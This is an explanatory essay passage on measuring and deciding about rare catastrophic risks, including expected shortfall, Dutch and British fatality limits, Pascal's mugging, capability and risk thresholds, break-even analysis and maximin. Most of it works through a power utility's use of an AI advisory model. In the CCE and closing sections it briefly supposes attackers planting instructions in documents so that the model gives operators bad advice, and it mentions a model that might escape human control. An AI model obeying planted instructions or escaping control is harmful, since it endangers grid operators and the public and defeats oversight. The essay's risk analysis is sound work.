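Some measures distinguish the two hazards without assigning a special value to catastrophes. One is expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. International banking rules use the worst 2.5% for trading losses.

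Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. For the hazard that kills one person every year, it is one death. For the hazard with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, it is (0.000001 × 1,000,000) / 0.01, or 100 deaths. Financial firms also use a simpler measure, value at risk, which is the loss they expect to exceed in only 1% of cases. For the million-death hazard, value at risk is zero because the chance of the catastrophe is far below 1%.

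Expected shortfall also distinguishes between the two electricity companies that had the same expected loss of $80,000 a year. One had a constant risk of a $100,000 nuisance fault, and its expected shortfall for the worst 1% of years is $100,000. The other had a 0.1% chance of a $50 million regional outage and a 2% chance of a $1 million local one. Its worst 1% of years includes all the regional outages and some of the local ones, so its expected shortfall is (0.1% × $50 million + 0.9% × $1 million) / 1%, or $5.9 million.

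Safety regulators have a different tool, a limit on how often accidents may kill at least a given number of people. In effect, they draw a maximum height for the exceedance curve. The Dutch criterion for hazardous industrial sites is

yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths ≤ 1/(1,000 × N²)

for accidents with at least ten deaths. A site may have an accident that kills ten or more people once in 100,000 years, but one that kills 100 or more only once in ten million years. Ten times as many deaths have to be a hundred times as rare. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive has used a limit of once in 5,000 years for an accident that kills at least 50 people. Analysts often extend it so that ten times as many deaths have to be only ten times as rare, which adds no extra aversion to large accidents.

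The next table applies these measures to the two hazards. It extends both limits well beyond the range regulators intended, to show how they differ.

| Measure | One death every year | One-in-a-million chance of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Average deaths in the worst 1% of years | 1 | 100 |
| Average deaths in the worst 0.01% of years | 1 | 10,000 |
| Frequency compared with the British limit | 100 times too high | 100 times too high |
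| Frequency compared with the Dutch limit | 1,000 times too high | A billion times too high |

Hazards that follow either limit have heavy tails. A hazard exactly on the extended British line has a Pareto exponent of 1, so its expected death toll would be infinite if there were no ceiling on the number of deaths. On the Dutch line the exponent is 2, and the expected toll is finite.

Limits of this kind can still give odd results. Suppose one site has a yearly chance of two in ten million of an accident that kills 100 people, and no other risks. It breaks the Dutch limit, although its expected toll is 0.00002 deaths a year. A second site has a yearly chance of nine in a million of an accident that kills ten people, and nine in 100 million of one that kills 100. It passes, although its expected toll is about five times as high, so a regulator who cared only about saving lives would fix the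 second site first.

Applying a death limit to AI would be harder still. The Dutch rule covers one site at a time, but 1,000 companies might use the same model. Even if each stayed within the limit, a single flaw could cause accidents at all of them on the same day. The Dutch formula also allows an accident that kills a million people only once in a quadrillion years. No developer could show that a model met that limit, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far greater.

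Expected shortfall has its own weakness because it relies on the part of the distribution with the least data. For Pareto losses, the worst 1% average about $720 million if the exponent is 1.1 and about $280 million if it is 1.2. With data from only 50 events, it would be very hard to tell which exponent is right. A developer should therefore publish expected shortfall with a range, beside the expected loss, and not treat it as a more accurate replacement.

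### When tiny probabilities take over

The opposite objection is that expected loss gives catastrophes too much weight. If the stakes are large enough, a made-up probability can outweigh everything people know.

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. He promises to bring back double the money the next day, then ten times as much, but Pascal refuses both offers. When the mugger promises 2,000 times as much, Pascal replies that a larger promise is also less believable. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth only one happy day to Pascal, so he hands it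 over.

Pascal's reply to the 2,000-fold offer was sound, because a bigger promise makes a worse deal if its probability falls faster than the promise grows. His mistake was to fix the probability before hearing the offer. But nobody can be sure that probabilities always fall fast enough, and it is strange that refusing to hand over a wallet should depend on believing they do.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism about disasters as the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* extends the problem to extinction. A mugger asks for a free pint of beer and argues that buying it could, with a minute probability, affect humanity's long-term future. The argument requires no magic, because small acts do sometimes have large effects.

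Refusing to follow such arguments also has drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), a person who is about to die holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further ticket gives ten times as many years, with 99.9% of the previous ticket's chance of working. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but its chance of working is below one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

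Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to choose between gambles with tiny probabilities and enormous payoffs has to accept one of three unattractive conclusions. A "reckless" theory gives up any certain gain for a tiny chance of a large enough one. A "timid" theory sometimes turns down a vastly larger gain because it is very slightly less likely. A third kind denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They say a similar problem arises for losses, such as years of suffering.

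The paradox has little force, though, when only people alive today are counted. If a sequence starts with one certain death, and each step makes the toll ten times larger and lowers its probability by 0.1%, then after ten steps the toll is ten billion, more than everyone on Earth, and the probability is still 99%. A one-in-10-quadrillion chance of killing all eight billion people adds less than a millionth of an expected death. Tiny probabilities dominate the expected loss only when someone also counts immense numbers of future people or puts no limit on how bad an outcome can be.

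A natural defence is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas explain that the simple version fails because almost any outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail, so a person could split a likely disaster into thousands of unlikely versions and ignore each one. They suggest a better rule of setting aside the most extreme ends of the whole distribution and using them only to break ties. But with the Pareto losses, setting aside the worst 1% would remove two-thirds of the expected loss.

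Thresholds for calling an outcome "extremely unlikely" also tend to be too high. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that climate scientists use the term for anything with a probability of up to 5%. That would cover most of what people insure against, including car crashes and dying in a given year. He attributes around half or more of the expected harm from climate change to outcomes in this range.

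Another response is to say that badness has a limit, so that beyond some point more deaths hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of this for harms, since an extra year of misery doesn't seem to become less bad because others have suffered too. A limit would also make our decisions depend on distant events. If terrible things had happened in another galaxy long ago, the total might already be close to the limit, and preventing a disaster on Earth would hardly matter.

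Some small probabilities still deserve weight. Astronomers use collision records and orbits to estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact at about one in a hundred million per year, whereas the mugger offered only his word. The objection also doesn't apply to most current disputes about AI. The 272 experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and even the lowest figure from the forecasting tournament was one in 10,000. Those estimates may be wrong, but they are far too large to raise Pascal's problem. The objection would apply to a campaigner who defended a particular AI law by arguing that it had a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving trillions of future lives.

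### What if the severity is infinite?

Some safety engineers have met the same problem in safety cases for advanced AI, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) remark that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, its severity "would appear to be infinite".

Treating extinction as infinitely severe makes the formula useless for comparing options that carry any chance of it. A 1% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-billion chance would have the same expected loss, so a safeguard that reduced the first to the second would appear to achieve nothing. Withholding the model could also have an infinite expected loss, if there is even a tiny chance that the model would have prevented a pandemic that causes extinction.

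Feakins and colleagues would use a principle from British safety law, which requires companies to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". A company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This means judging whether the next safeguard is worthwhile, which is often easier than judging the total risk. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the principle works only if somebody puts a finite value on the harm.

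Suppose extinction is counted as the deaths of the eight billion people now alive. A $1 billion safeguard that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million prevents 8,000 expected deaths at $125,000 each, and a company could hardly call that cost disproportionate. If the safeguard cuts the chance by only one in a trillion, it costs $125 billion per expected death prevented, and the company could reasonably refuse to buy it. Counting 10 quadrillion future people as well would lower that cost to about $100,000 per expected death. The company would then have to buy the safeguard, even though its evidence about the model would be the same.

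## How can one decide when the likelihood is unknown?

Companies often have to decide what to do about a hazard before anyone can say how likely it is. Suppose a utility's control-room operators want to consult a general-purpose AI model 1,000 times a year. The utility expects the model to save $10 million a year, but wrong advice at a bad moment could cause a $5 billion blackout across several states. (The 2003 North American blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.) The utility can let operators act on the advice directly, pay $2 million a year for engineers to check it in a simulator, or do without the model. Several methods can guide this choice without a precise likelihood, but they give different answers.

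### Starting from the damage

In 2016 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, outlined Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), a method for protecting power plants, pipelines and similar systems from sabotage. It assumes that an advanced attacker who targets an organisation will get in. Analysts therefore ask how much damage an attacker could do from inside, instead of estimating the chance of a break-in.

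Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, describe how to rank the possible events. The team assumes that the attacker already has every password, understands the equipment and has the necessary tools. It sets a minimum level of damage, such as an outage that costs more than $1 million to repair, and lists events that would exceed it. It then drops any event that a cyberattack could not cause and scores the rest on six criteria, giving 0, 1, 3 or 5 points for each:

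severity = (3 × area + 3 × duration + 3 × breadth + 2 × integrity + 2 × safety + cost) / 70

Breadth is how widely the attack affects the utility's systems, and integrity is how much the owner could trust them after repairs. Each utility can choose its own weights. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a power plant where a loss of power disabled the control system and the oil pumps failed to start. The turbine damage cost $42 million in repairs and lost income, and the event scored 38 points out of 70, or 54%.

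For the events with the highest scores, the team works out how an attacker could cause them and tries to block that route, preferably with a physical change to the equipment. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes a gas company that narrowed thousands of miles of pipeline to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices that needed better protection. The programme has received more than $40 million in federal funding since 2018 and carried out more than 35 training and security projects, or roughly $1 million per project, which a large utility could afford but a small one might not.

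CCE can't rank two equally bad events. An attacker might feed operators false readings so that they cut power unnecessarily, or hide instructions in a document so that the AI model gives them bad advice. If either attack could black out several states for two days, both might score 54 out of 70. A utility with money to prevent only one needs to know which is more likely. The later steps of CCE help a little, because they show how much access and knowledge each attack would take, but a utility that uses this to choose between them is roughly estimating likelihood.

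The scores also have some of the faults of a risk matrix. The top band for area starts at 1,500 megawatts of lost supply to customers, so losing 1,600 megawatts scores the same as losing 16,000. With the suggested weights, a cost that could bankrupt the utility adds only five points out of 70.

Peterson (2021), who writes about the security of industrial control systems, liked much of CCE but was disappointed that it is not primarily a method for reducing consequences. That criticism has some merit. A utility that believes attackers will get in should also spend money on restoring power faster, which helps regardless of what caused the blackout.

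CCE suits attacks better than accidents, because a model's mistakes aren't timed to do the most harm. A utility that assumed they would always happen at the worst moment would have to reject almost every use of AI.

### What a capability threshold leaves out

SaferAI's raters found no probabilities of harm in most AI developers' safety frameworks, which rely instead on capability thresholds. A developer tests whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. If it can, the developer must add safeguards before releasing it, regardless of how likely an attack is.

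The method needs only test results, which developers can produce themselves. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider such results much less uncertain than estimates of risk. But the tests don't show how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are or how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues warn that ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, because other obstacles may prevent the harm. It can also make them too lenient, because a modest ability can do a lot of damage if millions of people have access to it.

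*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves", so a test score should be an input to a risk estimate, not a substitute for one. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test shows only the least a model can do, because testers may fail to bring out its full ability. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers' frameworks pay less attention to deployment, such as which tools a model can use and who has access to it.

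A capability threshold could favour the model that is worse for the utility. Suppose model A gives wrong advice once in 1,000 uses and can't plan a cyberattack, while model B gives wrong advice once in 100,000 uses but can plan one. A typical framework would require extra safeguards for B and none for A, although A is 100 times as likely to mislead an operator. B may well need protection against misuse, but the framework doesn't address the utility's problem, which is wrong advice.

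### Setting a limit on the risk itself

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood of harm of a given size. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues want AI developers to set such limits, but for now mainly as a way to choose capability thresholds.

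Suppose a developer will accept a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that criminals use its model to cause $1 billion in damage. Using a risk model, it estimates that the chance would be one in 50,000 if the AI could solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and one in 8,000 if it could solve 60%. The developer therefore sets its capability threshold between 40% and 60%. When a new model is ready, staff only have to compare its test score with the threshold.

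Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold doesn't remove the uncertainty, because an error in the risk model puts the capability threshold in the wrong place. But the developer estimates the risk before it knows the new model's score, so it has less opportunity to adjust the estimate to suit a product it wants to sell. Risk thresholds also let a developer treat different hazards consistently, since a limit on expected deaths can apply to both cyberattacks and biological weapons.

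Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check companies' risk estimates, or require separate assessors for each step of an attack, to keep companies from producing estimates just below the limit. An assessor who estimates only how easily terrorists could acquire a pathogen would find it harder to steer the total below the limit. Until estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A company that crossed a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

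Somebody still has to choose the limit, and other industries offer little consistent guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. It also matters whether the limit applies to each user of a model or to all of them together. If 500 utilities use the same model and each runs the permitted one-in-10,000 yearly risk of a major blackout, the country can expect one about every 20 years.

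For hazards that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk rather than the total. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if every developer compares its model with competitors' latest ones, each increase can look small while the total keeps growing.

Caputo and colleagues propose setting several tiers of risk instead of a single limit, and deciding the response to each in advance. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They would base tiers on numbers where possible, on detailed scenarios where numbers are too uncertain, and on capabilities only where scenarios don't work either. They think numerical tiers suit cyberattacks because attackers will probably use AI on weak systems before strong ones, so small losses should give some warning of large ones. A utility could similarly learn from near misses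 by recording every piece of bad advice that an operator rejected.

Developers that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice must add a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model, errors in their assessments and safeguards that fail. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, but it mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments, which suggests a way to set it. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare failures, for instance, were off by a factor of about 20 on average. A developer that relied on such forecasts and had a limit of one in 10,000 could require an estimate below one in 200,000. That margin still wouldn't cover every error, and a wider one would keep a larger number of useful models off the market.

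It is unclear whether the Code would cover the utility's case. It lists harm to critical infrastructure among the examples that developers must consider, but its four specified risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) do not include bad advice to operators. The Code also covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a developer could argue that older models make the same mistakes. A developer that did include the risk could use a limit on the error rate where capability tiers were unsuitable.

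### How likely would the harm have to be?

Break-even analysis starts with the cost of a precaution and asks how likely the harm would have to be for the precaution to pay for itself:

break-even likelihood = yearly cost of the precaution / loss it would prevent

For the utility's simulator checks, this is $2 million / $5 billion, or 0.04% a year, so the checks are worth their cost if they prevent more than one blackout in 2,500 years on average. If they would catch only nine in ten of the mistakes that lead to blackouts, the yearly likelihood without them would have to be above 0.044% for the checks to be worth their cost. American agencies have used this method for rules against terrorism, where they could estimate the cost of a rule but not the chance of an attack. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has defended it for cases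 where agencies can't put a number on the benefits.

The utility must then judge whether the likelihood could plausibly be that high. In the earlier grid example, the model made one error in 10,000 uses and one error in 100 caused an outage, so 1,000 uses a year gave a 0.1% yearly chance of an outage. Suppose the true error rate could be up to ten times higher or lower, and engineers think that between one in 100 and one in ten of these outages would grow into a $5 billion blackout. The yearly chance of such a blackout is then between 0.0001% and 0.1%.

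The break-even point of 0.04% is inside this range but near the top. A middle estimate is about 0.003%, and the average is about 0.014% if every tenfold step in the range is equally likely. On these figures, the checks probably aren't worth $2 million a year. An equally effective precaution that cost $100,000 a year would be worth it, because its break-even likelihood is only 0.002%.

The break-even likelihood depends heavily on the size of the loss. For the checks, it could be anywhere from 0.2%, if a blackout would cost $1 billion, to 0.01%, if it would cost $20 billion. It also depends on whose loss counts. A utility that would pay only a tenth of the $5 billion would get a break-even likelihood of 0.4% and might refuse a precaution that is worthwhile for the public. Methods that compare costs and benefits are also hard to apply to harms that have no price, as Ziosi and colleagues note.

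Two other mistakes are easy to make. One is to justify many precautions with the same loss. If the chance of a $5 billion blackout is 0.1% a year, removing it entirely is worth $5 million a year. Each of ten $2 million precautions might look worthwhile alone, but the utility should buy at most two of them. The other is to apply the method to losses so large that almost any precaution looks worthwhile. Against a $5 trillion loss, a $2 million precaution would be worthwhile if it removed a yearly chance of one in 2.5 million, and hardly anyone could rule out a likelihood that small.

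### How strong is the evidence?

A likelihood of 0.03% could come from years of records or from a guess. Aven, who surveyed the definitions of risk, wants analysts who give a number or range to also report how strong the evidence for it is. He and Roger Flage listed four signs of weak evidence: the assumptions are strong simplifications, reliable data are missing, experts disagree, and nobody understands the process well enough to predict it.

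Aven also suggested using the strength of the evidence to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A risk estimated to be far below the acceptable limit is acceptable unless the evidence is weak, while one only slightly below the limit is acceptable only if the evidence is strong. The method requires little more than the analysts' time, but people can disagree about what counts as weak evidence, and a manager who dislikes an estimate can dismiss it by calling the evidence weak.

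Knowing how strong the evidence for a probability is helps a company decide whether to investigate before it spends money, because more information is much more likely to change a guess than a figure based on years of records. Some statisticians would object that a probability already reflects how little someone knows. They are right when nobody can delay or change the decision.

The utility only needs to know whether the likelihood is above or below 0.04% a year. If at most one outage in ten becomes a $5 billion blackout, the chance of such a blackout stays below that threshold as long as the model's error rate is below one in 2,500. By the rule of three, 7,500 test questions without an error would support an error rate that low. An engineer who needs a minute per answer could check them in 125 hours, which costs far less than $2 million. If one answer is wrong, the utility would need about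 12,000 tests in total with no further errors.

The tests would strengthen the evidence only for the error rate. The utility would still be guessing how many errors get past its operators and how many outages spread. It could study the operators by giving them bad advice in a simulator, and the spread of outages with the computer models that engineers use to plan the grid. None of this would show how likely an attack is.

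### Guarding against the worst case

Some decision rules need no probabilities at all. The best known is maximin, which means comparing the worst outcome of each option and choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the model may have a flaw that would cause the $5 billion blackout this year, and that the simulator checks would certainly catch it. A flawed model saves nothing. The table gives the utility's gain or loss for the year:

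| Choice | Model is sound | Model has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Use it without checks | $10 million gain | $5 billion loss |
| Use it with checks | $8 million gain | $2 million loss |
| Do without it | No change | No change |

Under maximin, the utility rejects the model because the worst outcome of using it, a $2 million loss, is worse than no change. It would do so even if the chance of a flaw were one in a million, giving up a likely gain of $8 million to avoid a smaller loss.

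A less cautious rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest possible maximum regret, where regret is how far a result falls short of the best one available in the same situation. A utility that did without the model would have a regret of $10 million if the model is sound and zero if it is flawed. Using the model with checks would lead to a regret of $2 million in either case, while using it without checks could lead to a regret of $5 billion. Under this rule, the utility should therefore use the model with checks.

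Using the model with checks has the highest expected value over a very wide range of likelihoods, from a 0.04% to an 80% chance of a flaw. Analysts who work on climate and disasters use a method called robust decision making to look for choices that hold over a wide range. They test each option against many possible futures. Ziosi and colleagues say that nobody has tested the method much on advanced AI.

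But these results depend on which outcomes people treat as possible. If the checks could fail, the worst outcome of using them becomes a loss of $5.002 billion, and doing without the model becomes the best option under minimax regret too. Expected value changes much less. If the checks miss one flaw in ten, using the model with them is still the best option when the chance of a flaw is between 0.044% and about 1.6%.

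Doing without the model isn't safe either, because a tired operator might miss a fault that the model would have noticed, and that could also cause a $5 billion blackout. All three choices then have a catastrophic worst case, so maximin doesn't help in choosing between them. Sunstein has long made this objection to strict versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should prevent possible harm without waiting for proof. Every option carries some risk, so a rule against taking any risk forbids them all, including doing nothing.

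In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein argued that governments would usually make people worse off by adopting the maximin rule, but he allowed three exceptions. The first is when the worst case is so likely or so terrible that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify preventing it anyway. The second is when the distribution of outcomes has a heavy tail, and the third is when nobody can assign probabilities at all. Even in the last two cases, he warned, the rule is harder to justify if removing the danger would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large benefits.

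The utility doesn't fit these conditions well, because it can at least put a range on the likelihood, and a region can recover from a blackout. A developer deciding whether to release a model that might escape human control fits them better, though withholding the model could also mean giving up very large benefits.

### Choosing for the control room

Applied to the same model and the same blackout, the methods lead to these recommendations:

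| Method | What the utility should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | Block the routes to a blackout | The damage is severe enough |
| Capability threshold | Use the model without checks | The threshold doesn't cover bad advice |
| Risk threshold of 0.01% a year | Add checks or get better evidence | The estimates run from 0.0001% to 0.1% |
| Break-even analysis | Skip the $2 million checks | The likelihood is probably below 0.04% |
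| Strength of evidence | Test the model first | Most of the estimate is guesswork |
| Maximin | Do without the model | It avoids even a $2 million loss |
| Minimax regret | Use the model with checks | The largest regret is only $2 million |

The last two rows assume that the checks always work and that doing without the model is safe.

The capability threshold is the easiest to set aside, because it was designed for another hazard. The conflict between break-even analysis and CCE is more serious. Under break-even analysis, the checks appear to cost too much for the accidents they would prevent, but the estimated range of likelihoods leaves out deliberate attacks. If someone can plant instructions in documents that the model reads, its error rate on ordinary questions is little evidence of the chance of a blackout. The utility could reasonably use tests and break-even analysis for accidents,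 and CCE for attacks.

A cheaper precaution would settle much of the disagreement. Touzet and colleagues found that five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, all combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for the model itself, because its developers can't fully explain how it works. But engineers could install a device that stops any switching command that would overload a power line, whether the command came from a misled operator or an attacker. If it cost $100,000 a year and prevented nearly all of the $5 billion blackouts, it would pay for itself at the middle estimate of 0.003%, and it would also block the attack route that worries a CCE team. The device would have to be separate from the control system, since CCE assumes that an attacker already has every password.
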